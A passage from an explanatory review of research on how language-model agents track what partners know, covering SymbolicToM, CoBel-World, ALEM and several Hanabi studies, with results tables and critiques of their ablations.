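| What Alice thinks Bob believes | Basket | Basket |

For each sentence of the story, the program does the following:

1. It finds stored facts that the new sentence contradicts, such as "the celery is in the basket".
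2. A language model states the result of the action, and the program adds this to the true state.
3. The program identifies the witnesses, meaning the characters whom the graph connects to the place where the action happened.
4. It updates the witnesses' graphs and removes their outdated facts. It updates a graph of what one character thinks another believes only if both were witnesses.

When a character enters a room, the program also copies what is visible there into that character's graph.

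To work out where Bob thinks Alice will look for the celery, the program selects the graph of what Bob thinks Alice believes. It gives the language model only the story sentences behind that graph and asks, "Where is the celery?" The model doesn't have to reason about beliefs, because the program has removed everything that Alice missed.

Sclar and colleagues tested this on ToMi, a set of stories much like the one about the celery, with 100 questions of each type. GPT-4 improved on every type of belief question:

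| Question | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with SymbolicToM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-order, character is right | 83% | 98% |
| First-order, character is wrong | 73% | 94% |
| Second-order, character is right | 36% | 98% |
| Second-order, character is wrong | 64% | 89% |
| Where the object really is | 100% | 94% |

With SymbolicToM, the model's accuracy rose from 62% to 100% in longer stories with three active characters. The gains on second-order questions are much larger here than in the bomb game, which makes sense because SymbolicToM stores exactly the information needed to answer them.

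However, the stories are easier to track than a game because a narrator reports every action, including those that some characters miss. In a story set in the small house, the narrator would say that the partner put the key in the vase, but a player in the game never reads that sentence. The graphs also store only positive facts, so they cannot record that the key is *not* on the table.

SymbolicToM would also need a way to handle messages. Sclar and colleagues say that spoken information should go only into the graphs of characters who heard it, but they did not test this because the ToMi stories contain no such exchanges. Alpha's announcement about Room 8 would need an entry such as "Charlie has heard that Alpha is going to Room 8" rather than "Charlie believes Alpha is in Room 8".

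Researchers have since tried other ways to store nested beliefs. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) turns SymbolicToM into two prompts. The model writes the tracker itself in the first and answers from it in the second. *BeliefNest* (2025) represents beliefs in *Minecraft* as simulations inside simulations, so an agent can act on what it thinks another player believes.

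### Recording a partner's beliefs during play

*Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* brings this idea into team tasks with a system called CoBel-World. If Bob says he found an apple in the bedroom, Alice records:

```
Alice BELIEVE (Bob BELIEVE (apple IN bedroom))
```

Before the task starts, the agents agree on what kinds of belief to record, and each agent then keeps its own record. On each update, a language model revises the agent's beliefs about the world and about its partner, and predicts what the partner will do next. The agent sends a message only if it finds that the partner is missing something important or that their plans may conflict, for example because both intend to search the same room.

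The researchers compared CoBel-World with two earlier systems on household tasks such as setting a table. CoELA writes messages at fixed points, and CaPo holds discussions when certain events occur. The results below are for GPT-4o agents that received text descriptions of everything in their current room:

| System | Steps to finish | Message tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoELA | 60.5 | 993 |
| CaPo | 59.9 | 11,324 |
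| CoBel-World | 52.3 | 314 |

CoBel-World agents finished sooner and used far fewer words. The record can also help when only one agent keeps it. In a separate test where pairs of agents carried objects to a destination, two CoELA agents delivered 63% of the objects, one agent of each kind delivered 73%, and two CoBel-World agents delivered 80%.

The ablation does not show how much tracking the partner's beliefs helps. Replacing the formal notation with ordinary language raised the number of steps only from 52 to 55, so the notation matters little. Removing the belief process raised it to 68, but that process includes updating the agent's own beliefs, tracking the partner's, predicting plans and deciding when to speak, and any of these could explain the slowdown. Without this process, the system was also slower than both CoELA and CaPo, so the ablation may have removed something that any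 competent agent needs. Removing only the entries about the partner would have been more informative.

CoBel-World's equations update an agent's beliefs about its partner from messages, but not from what the partner could see. If Alice and Bob both look at an apple in the kitchen without mentioning it, Alice does not learn from this step that Bob knows where it is. SymbolicToM would record that Bob knows, but Sclar and colleagues did not test it with messages. The annotators' criteria show that the bomb game requires both kinds of evidence.

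### Do newer models still need the help?

The closest recent counterpart to the bomb experiment is ALEM, a survival game from *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026). Three agents use a text interface to explore, gather materials and fight. Some tasks require them to act at the same time, and others require one agent to finish what another started. Each agent's prompt contains the last eight observations and actions, messages from teammates, and private notes that the agent can rewrite each turn.

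Tessera and colleagues removed these aids one at a time on the hardest setting. The scores are percentages of the maximum reward for coordinated tasks:

| Version | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All aids | 17.5% | 8.8% |
| No private notes | 13.1% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning reduced (Gemini) or off (Gemma) | 9.7% | 5.5% |
| No messages | 5.3% | 3.8% |

Messages mattered far more than private notes. The notes made almost no difference to Gemma. They may have helped Gemini, but this is uncertain because there were only ten games per version, and the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's full score runs from 13.5% to 21.5%.

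The content of the notes may explain this. Gemini's notes contained an ordered plan 69% of the time, sometimes with an action for each coming turn. Gemma mostly wrote one-line summaries of its position and status, which the next observation would repeat. The bomb game's belief text was more useful because it recorded facts that would otherwise disappear. However, ALEM doesn't quiz agents about what their teammates know, so its results show whether notes help a team coordinate, not whether they improve beliefs about partners.

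Teams of different models coordinated less well than teams of identical ones. Tessera and colleagues tested six mixed teams, and all six scored below the average of their members' single-model teams, by 3.3 percentage points overall. This may be because an agent can more easily guess what a copy of itself knows and intends, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) separated several kinds of information about a partner. Two agents, a robot and a simulated human, did 1,000 household tasks without sending each other messages. A program gave each agent a record of the objects it had seen. In some versions, agents in the same room could also see each other's actions, or automatically shared what they knew about objects.

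All four models tested wasted less work when they could see their partner. For DeepSeek V3.2, unnecessary rearrangements fell from 38.2% of actions to 28.1%. Sharing object knowledge shortened tasks by 23% for DeepSeek and 25% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but changed success little.

For the small Llama 3.1 8B, however, sharing object knowledge alone lowered success from 60.9% to 54.3%. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't tell why new facts had appeared in its record, because nothing marked them as coming from the partner. When the model could also see what the partner was doing, success rose to 62.3%. This fits their explanation, but they did not try to fix the problem by labeling each fact with its source. Such labels would also help an agent judge what its partner knows, since a partner that supplied a fact presumably knew it at the time.

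The researchers also asked agents to predict the partner's next action before choosing their own. This lowered success in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2 to 7 points, even though the agents mentioned their partners much more often. The agents may have left tasks undone because they wrongly expected the partner to do them. Another possible cause is the limit of 250 tokens per decision, which had to cover both the prediction and the agent's own reasoning.

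This result doesn't show that tracking a partner's knowledge is harmful, because it concerns predictions of a partner's actions rather than a record of the partner's beliefs. Other recent results are mixed too. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent that estimated its partner's habits did better in a cooking game than other language-model agents. *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026) found that only agreed conventions significantly raised scores in the card game Hanabi. None of these experiments repeats the bomb-game comparison by giving a current model its full history and then adding or removing only a record of what its partners know.

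## Does it matter who keeps the record of what players know?

The belief text in the bomb-defusal game left out what teammates knew, and human annotators had to judge who knew what. The card game Hanabi is easier to study because every hint is public, so a program can work out exactly what each hint tells each player. Researchers can then compare a record that the game engine keeps with one that the model keeps.

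### One red clue

Hanabi players hold their cards facing outward, so each of the two to five players sees every hand but their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, numbered 1 to 5. Each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build a stack from 1 to 5 in each color and scores a point for every card on a stack, up to 25. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

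- Give a clue. The player names a color or a number and points to every card in one teammate's hand that matches. This costs one of the team's eight clue tokens.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it doesn't fit on a stack, the team loses one of its three lives.

The game ends early if the team runs out of lives. Otherwise, each player gets one more turn after the deck runs out.

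Suppose Alice and Bob hold two cards each (real hands have four or five). Alice says "red" and points to Bob's second card.

| Bob's card | What Alice sees | What the clue says directly | What the clue rules out | What is still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Yellow 5 | Nothing | Red | Any yellow, green, white or blue card |
| Second | Red 1 | Red | Every other color | Red 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 |

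Bob's first card can't be red, because Alice would have had to point to it too. Both players heard the clue, so Alice knows that Bob knows all this, and Bob knows that she knows.

Some knowledge stays private. If Alice holds the red 5, Bob can see it and conclude that his own red card isn't the 5. Alice can't see her hand, so she doesn't know that Bob has ruled this out.

Alice may also mean more than the clue states. If nobody has played a red card yet, the only playable red card is a 1, and Bob may guess that Alice spent a token because his card is playable, though the rules don't say that a clue means this. A program can list the cards that the clue leaves possible, but whether Bob should make that guess depends on how Alice gives clues.

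### Watson, Sherlock and Mycroft

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models on a text version of the game. Each model played in teams of two, three, four and five copies of itself, using the same ten deals for each team size. The three main settings differ in who keeps track of the clues:

- **Watson** describes the current state of the table, including the visible hands, the stacks, the discards and the tokens. It also lists what clues have directly said about every player's cards. Bob's first card would appear as unknown.
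- **Sherlock** adds the engine's list of every color and number that past clues leave possible for each card. The prompt also contains more detailed strategy advice than Watson's and a step-by-step routine that asks the model to calculate probabilities.
- **Mycroft** tells each player only what clues have directly said about its own cards. In every answer, the model has to write down what all the players can know about their hands. On its next turn it reads this back, along with its previous reasoning and the moves since then.

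The engine bases its list on clues alone, and players count the visible cards themselves, so a correct list is the same for everyone. In a five-player game, one list of 20 cards would be enough for the whole team. In Mycroft, each of the five agents keeps its own version, and the versions can differ.

### Who gained from the engine's list?

Reasoning models, which think at length before answering, generally scored above 13 points even in Watson, while the other models scored below 10. Sherlock widened this gap. The reasoning models improved, except o4-mini in games with four or five players. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini gained 2.7 points on average, and o4-mini gained 0.6. Of the non-reasoning models, only Mistral Medium 3 improved. Grok-3 lost 3.9 points and Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost 4.1.

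Ramesh and colleagues think the longer instructions confused the non-reasoning models. In one of their examples, a model has identified one of its cards as the yellow 5, and the yellow stack is at 2. The model writes that the next card should be a 3 but plays the 5 anyway. The researchers blame the advice to save critical cards, but that advice would have been a reason to keep the 5.

The order of the answer may better explain the losses in Sherlock. The Watson prompt put the reasoning first, while the Sherlock prompt put a rating of every move before the reasoning. A reasoning model can think privately before it writes the ratings, but a non-reasoning model has to rate the moves before it has reasoned about them. In the example, the model rated playing the yellow 5 at 0.9 out of 1 and then tried to justify it. Ramesh and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.1 also made mistakes after writing bad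 ratings, and suggest putting the reasoning first. The losses in Sherlock are therefore weak evidence that the engine's list harmed any model's play.

There is more direct evidence against the list. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, had already tested models on Hanabi along with other games of planning and negotiation. Their prompt describes the state of the game, includes the engine's list of possibilities and offers a menu of legal moves. Ramesh and colleagues took one five-player deal and had Grok-3-mini play it ten times with each of several prompts:

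| Prompt | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Watson | 12.2 |
| SPIN-Bench | 14.5 |
| SPIN-Bench without the list of possibilities | 15.4 |
| Sherlock | 16.1 |

Removing the list raised the score by 0.9 points. Ramesh and colleagues concluded that the model wasn't using the list, so they designed Sherlock to ask for probabilities. But Sherlock also restored the list, stated how many copies of each card the deck contains and announced the final round. Any of these changes could have produced Sherlock's higher score, and a version that asked for probabilities without the list would have helped separate their effects.

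Chance could also have a large effect on averages from ten runs of a single deal. One Watson game ended early with 3 points. Leaving it out would raise the Watson average from 12.2 to 13.2, a bigger change than the one from removing the list.

Part of Sherlock's advantage may come from making the model work more carefully. When Grok-3-mini wrote five answers per turn and chose the best, its Watson score rose by about 1.5 points in games with three or more players, while its Sherlock score rose by only 0.1.

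Scores also differ a lot between benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6 points with two players in SPIN-Bench, but 14.2 in the tests by Ramesh and colleagues. Ramesh and colleagues suspect an unstable test procedure, and point out that SPIN-Bench doesn't report how many games it used. SPIN-Bench also reports 16.4 points for o1 with two players, so its prompt didn't prevent o1 from playing well.

### Handing the record to the model

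Ramesh and colleagues ran four of the best reasoning models in Mycroft, and all four did worse than in Sherlock. The score fell by about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini, and 3.7 for both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is the best evidence in the study that having the engine keep the record helps.

However, the two settings differ in more than the record. Mycroft also leaves out what clues have directly told the other players, which even Watson includes. It includes the latest moves and the model's own earlier reasoning, which Sherlock doesn't. It also adds a lot of work to every turn, since a five-player game requires entries for 20 cards. For a small model the researchers later trained, Mycroft prompts were twice as long as Sherlock prompts, and the answers were about a third longer. A cleaner test would keep everything in Mycroft the same but replace the model's record with the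 engine's before each turn.

o4-mini scored about 3 points lower with Mycroft than with Watson, because it had gained so little from Sherlock. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 1 point lower, and Grok-3-mini scored roughly the same with both. Watson has the shortest prompt and only brief strategy advice, but the engine keeps its short list of direct facts. For these three models, that list helped at least as much as a fuller record they had to write themselves.

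The study did not test players that simply read the history of the game. Ramesh and colleagues considered giving each player all its earlier prompts and answers, but found that these would no longer fit in the context window after about 30 turns, and most games last 60 or more. The Mycroft harness already describes each recent move in a single line, so a plain list of all the moves would be far shorter. With that list in the prompt, a model could use the original clues to work out what every player knows, and a mistake on one turn would not carry over to the next.

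Every model except o3 scored lower in Mycroft with two players than with three or four, even though a two-player game has the fewest hands to track. This is puzzling if the amount of tracking is the main difficulty. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that tracking errors do more harm when there are only two players, which is plausible because no third player can give a helpful clue.

### How accurate were the models' records?

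Game scores show the damage from bad records only indirectly. Ramesh and colleagues therefore had a copy of o4-mini compare the models' records from five-player games with the engine's correct list and rate the records from 0 to 1.

| Rating | o4-mini | Grok-3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of what each player knows | 0.325 | 0.571 |
| Use of earlier turns | 0.202 | 0.391 |
| Consistency and completeness | 0.216 | 0.409 |
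| Overall | 0.252 | 0.459 |

Grok-3-mini kept the better record and lost fewer points in Mycroft. This fits the idea that bad records caused the losses, but the comparison covers only two models.

The judge gives each record an overall rating, which can differ from the share of entries that are correct. The appendix prints one rated record from each model next to the engine's list, so readers can count the correct entries. In the o4-mini example, the entries for 10 of the 20 cards are fully correct, and the rating is 0.17. In the Grok-3-mini example, 17 of 20 are correct and the rating is 0.8. The judge also criticized o4-mini for ignoring a teammate's discard, although its record has the one card whose color that teammate knew in the right position. The ratings probably put the two models in the right order, but they make o4-mini's record look worse than it was.

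All the errors in that o4-mini record are missing facts. On turn 10, the model correctly wrote that its first card was neither yellow nor a 2. On turn 15 it still held the same card, but it listed both yellow and 2 as possible. It lost facts this way about eight cards that nobody had played or discarded. A program keeping the record would have copied those entries unchanged.

In another Mycroft game in the appendix, the model wrongly recorded that clues had ruled out red for all of one teammate's cards, although the teammate was visibly holding a red 2 and a red 3. A truthful clue cannot rule out a card's real color, so a simple program could catch such errors by comparing the record with the visible hands, even if the model still wrote the record.

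A bad record doesn't always lead to a bad move. Grok-3-mini's record left out that a teammate already knew two of its own cards were 1s. The model then gave that teammate a white clue, reasoning that this would identify a playable white 1. If the record had been right, the teammate would have learned only the card's color. The clue identified the card only because the teammate already knew it was a 1.

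One better player can also help a team of weaker ones. When Grok-3-mini replaced one o4-mini in a five-player Mycroft team, the score rose by about 1.7 points. Ramesh and colleagues did not test whether Grok-3-mini helped by keeping a better record or by playing better in general.

### Training a small model to play

Ramesh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a small non-reasoning model. Training it to imitate games by o3 and Grok-3-mini raised its Sherlock score by about 21%. Reinforcement learning worked much better. For this, they started again from the original model, trained it on about 6,000 situations from o3's games, and rewarded moves according to o3's ratings. They trained it first in Sherlock and then in Mycroft.

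| Setting | Before training | After training | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sherlock | 4.8 | 12.3 | 7.5 |
| Mycroft | 1.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 |

These scores come from deals that were not in the training data. The trained model was still about 3 points behind o4-mini in each setting, but it beat GPT-4.1, the best non-reasoning model, by 4.2 points in Sherlock.

It is less clear that the model learned to track the game. The rewards depended only on its moves, not the accuracy of its record, and the researchers don't report ratings of its records before and after training. With training, the gap between Sherlock and Mycroft grew from 3.1 points to 4.0. If training had mainly improved the model's record, we would expect the gap to shrink. But the untrained model scored so low in Mycroft that it had few points left to lose, so the earlier gap may understate its trouble with tracking. The model's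 answers in Mycroft became longer as its play improved, so it may simply have learned to think more before moving.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks:

| Test | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group guessing game, first run | 61.0% | 73.0% |
| Group guessing game, second run | 60.5% | 71.5% |
| EventQA, 64,000 tokens | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| EventQA, 128,000 tokens | 62.6% | 66.8% |
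| EventQA, 800,000 tokens | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 48.7% | 50.0% |

In the guessing game, ten agents each propose a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. EventQA asks multiple-choice questions about events over time in long texts. The last two rows show little change, so the Hanabi training at least didn't damage those skills.

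Ramesh and colleagues attribute the EventQA gains to practice at tracking state in Mycroft. That may be right, but a search program selected the relevant passages, so the model never had to keep track of events across 800,000 tokens. Practice at careful reasoning could have produced the same gains. The researchers had already trained a version of the model in Sherlock alone, where the engine keeps the record. Testing that version on EventQA would show whether the additional practice in Mycroft made a difference.

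### What no engine can list

Even with a perfect record of what players know, a player can misread why a teammate gave a clue. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, had models such as GPT-5.2 play a reduced version of Hanabi. Most failures occurred because players made different assumptions about what a clue implies. Often the player receiving a clue assumed that the team would eventually play every card that had been clued, but the player giving it had followed no such rule. The engine would list the same possibilities under either assumption, so its list could not have prevented these failures.

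Asking a model to guess intentions can also make its play worse. In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues split each player's decision among several helpers, one of which had to infer what teammates meant by their past moves. With two players, one game reached 23 points, but a few others ended below 10. The researchers removed that helper from two-player games.

Agreeing in advance on what clues mean works better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), late-2026 models wrote programs that play Hanabi. Each model had two hours to write and test its program, which then played without calling the model again. The model decided what the program would store in its private memory and how to update it, and the program maintained that record during play.

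In one version of the experiment, the models also received a written guide to clue conventions that human players use. The programs then played two-player games with copies of themselves and with a bot that follows those conventions:

| Model | With a copy, no guide | With a copy, guide | With the bot, no guide | With the bot, guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.93 | 18.59 | 7.42 | 18.54 |
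| Claude Opus 5 | 20.00 | 20.05 | 12.38 | 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.69 | 21.53 | 12.09 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 21.81 | 14.87 | 20.25 |

The guide raised scores with the bot by 5 to 11 points. Better memory can't explain much of this, because when each program played with a copy of itself, scores rose by less than 2 points, except for GPT-5.6 Sol's, which fell. The programs must have gained mostly from knowing what the bot's clues meant and how it would interpret theirs.

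The scores with a copy are all above 17.5, which Chirra and colleagues cite as Ramesh and colleagues' earlier two-player result. The scoring was also stricter, since a team that lost all its lives received zero instead of keeping its points. But the newer models could test and revise their programs over many practice games, so we can't attribute the improvement to how they kept records. Chirra and colleagues also did not run the three settings, so their results don't show whether a current model would still lose points in Mycroft.

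Neural networks trained on billions of moves still do better at Hanabi, scoring more than 24 points when they play with copies of themselves. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this is because code that updates beliefs from a long history of play is hard to write, but they did not test this directly. The gap may also arise because the models were instructed to prepare for unfamiliar partners rather than to aim for the highest score with a copy.

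Their results in Yokai, another cooperative card game, suggest that memory itself need not be the obstacle. Playing with copies of themselves, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.5 in a version with perfect memory and 6.3 in one with imperfect memory, but Claude Fable 5.1's scored about the same in both, at 7.0 and 7.1.
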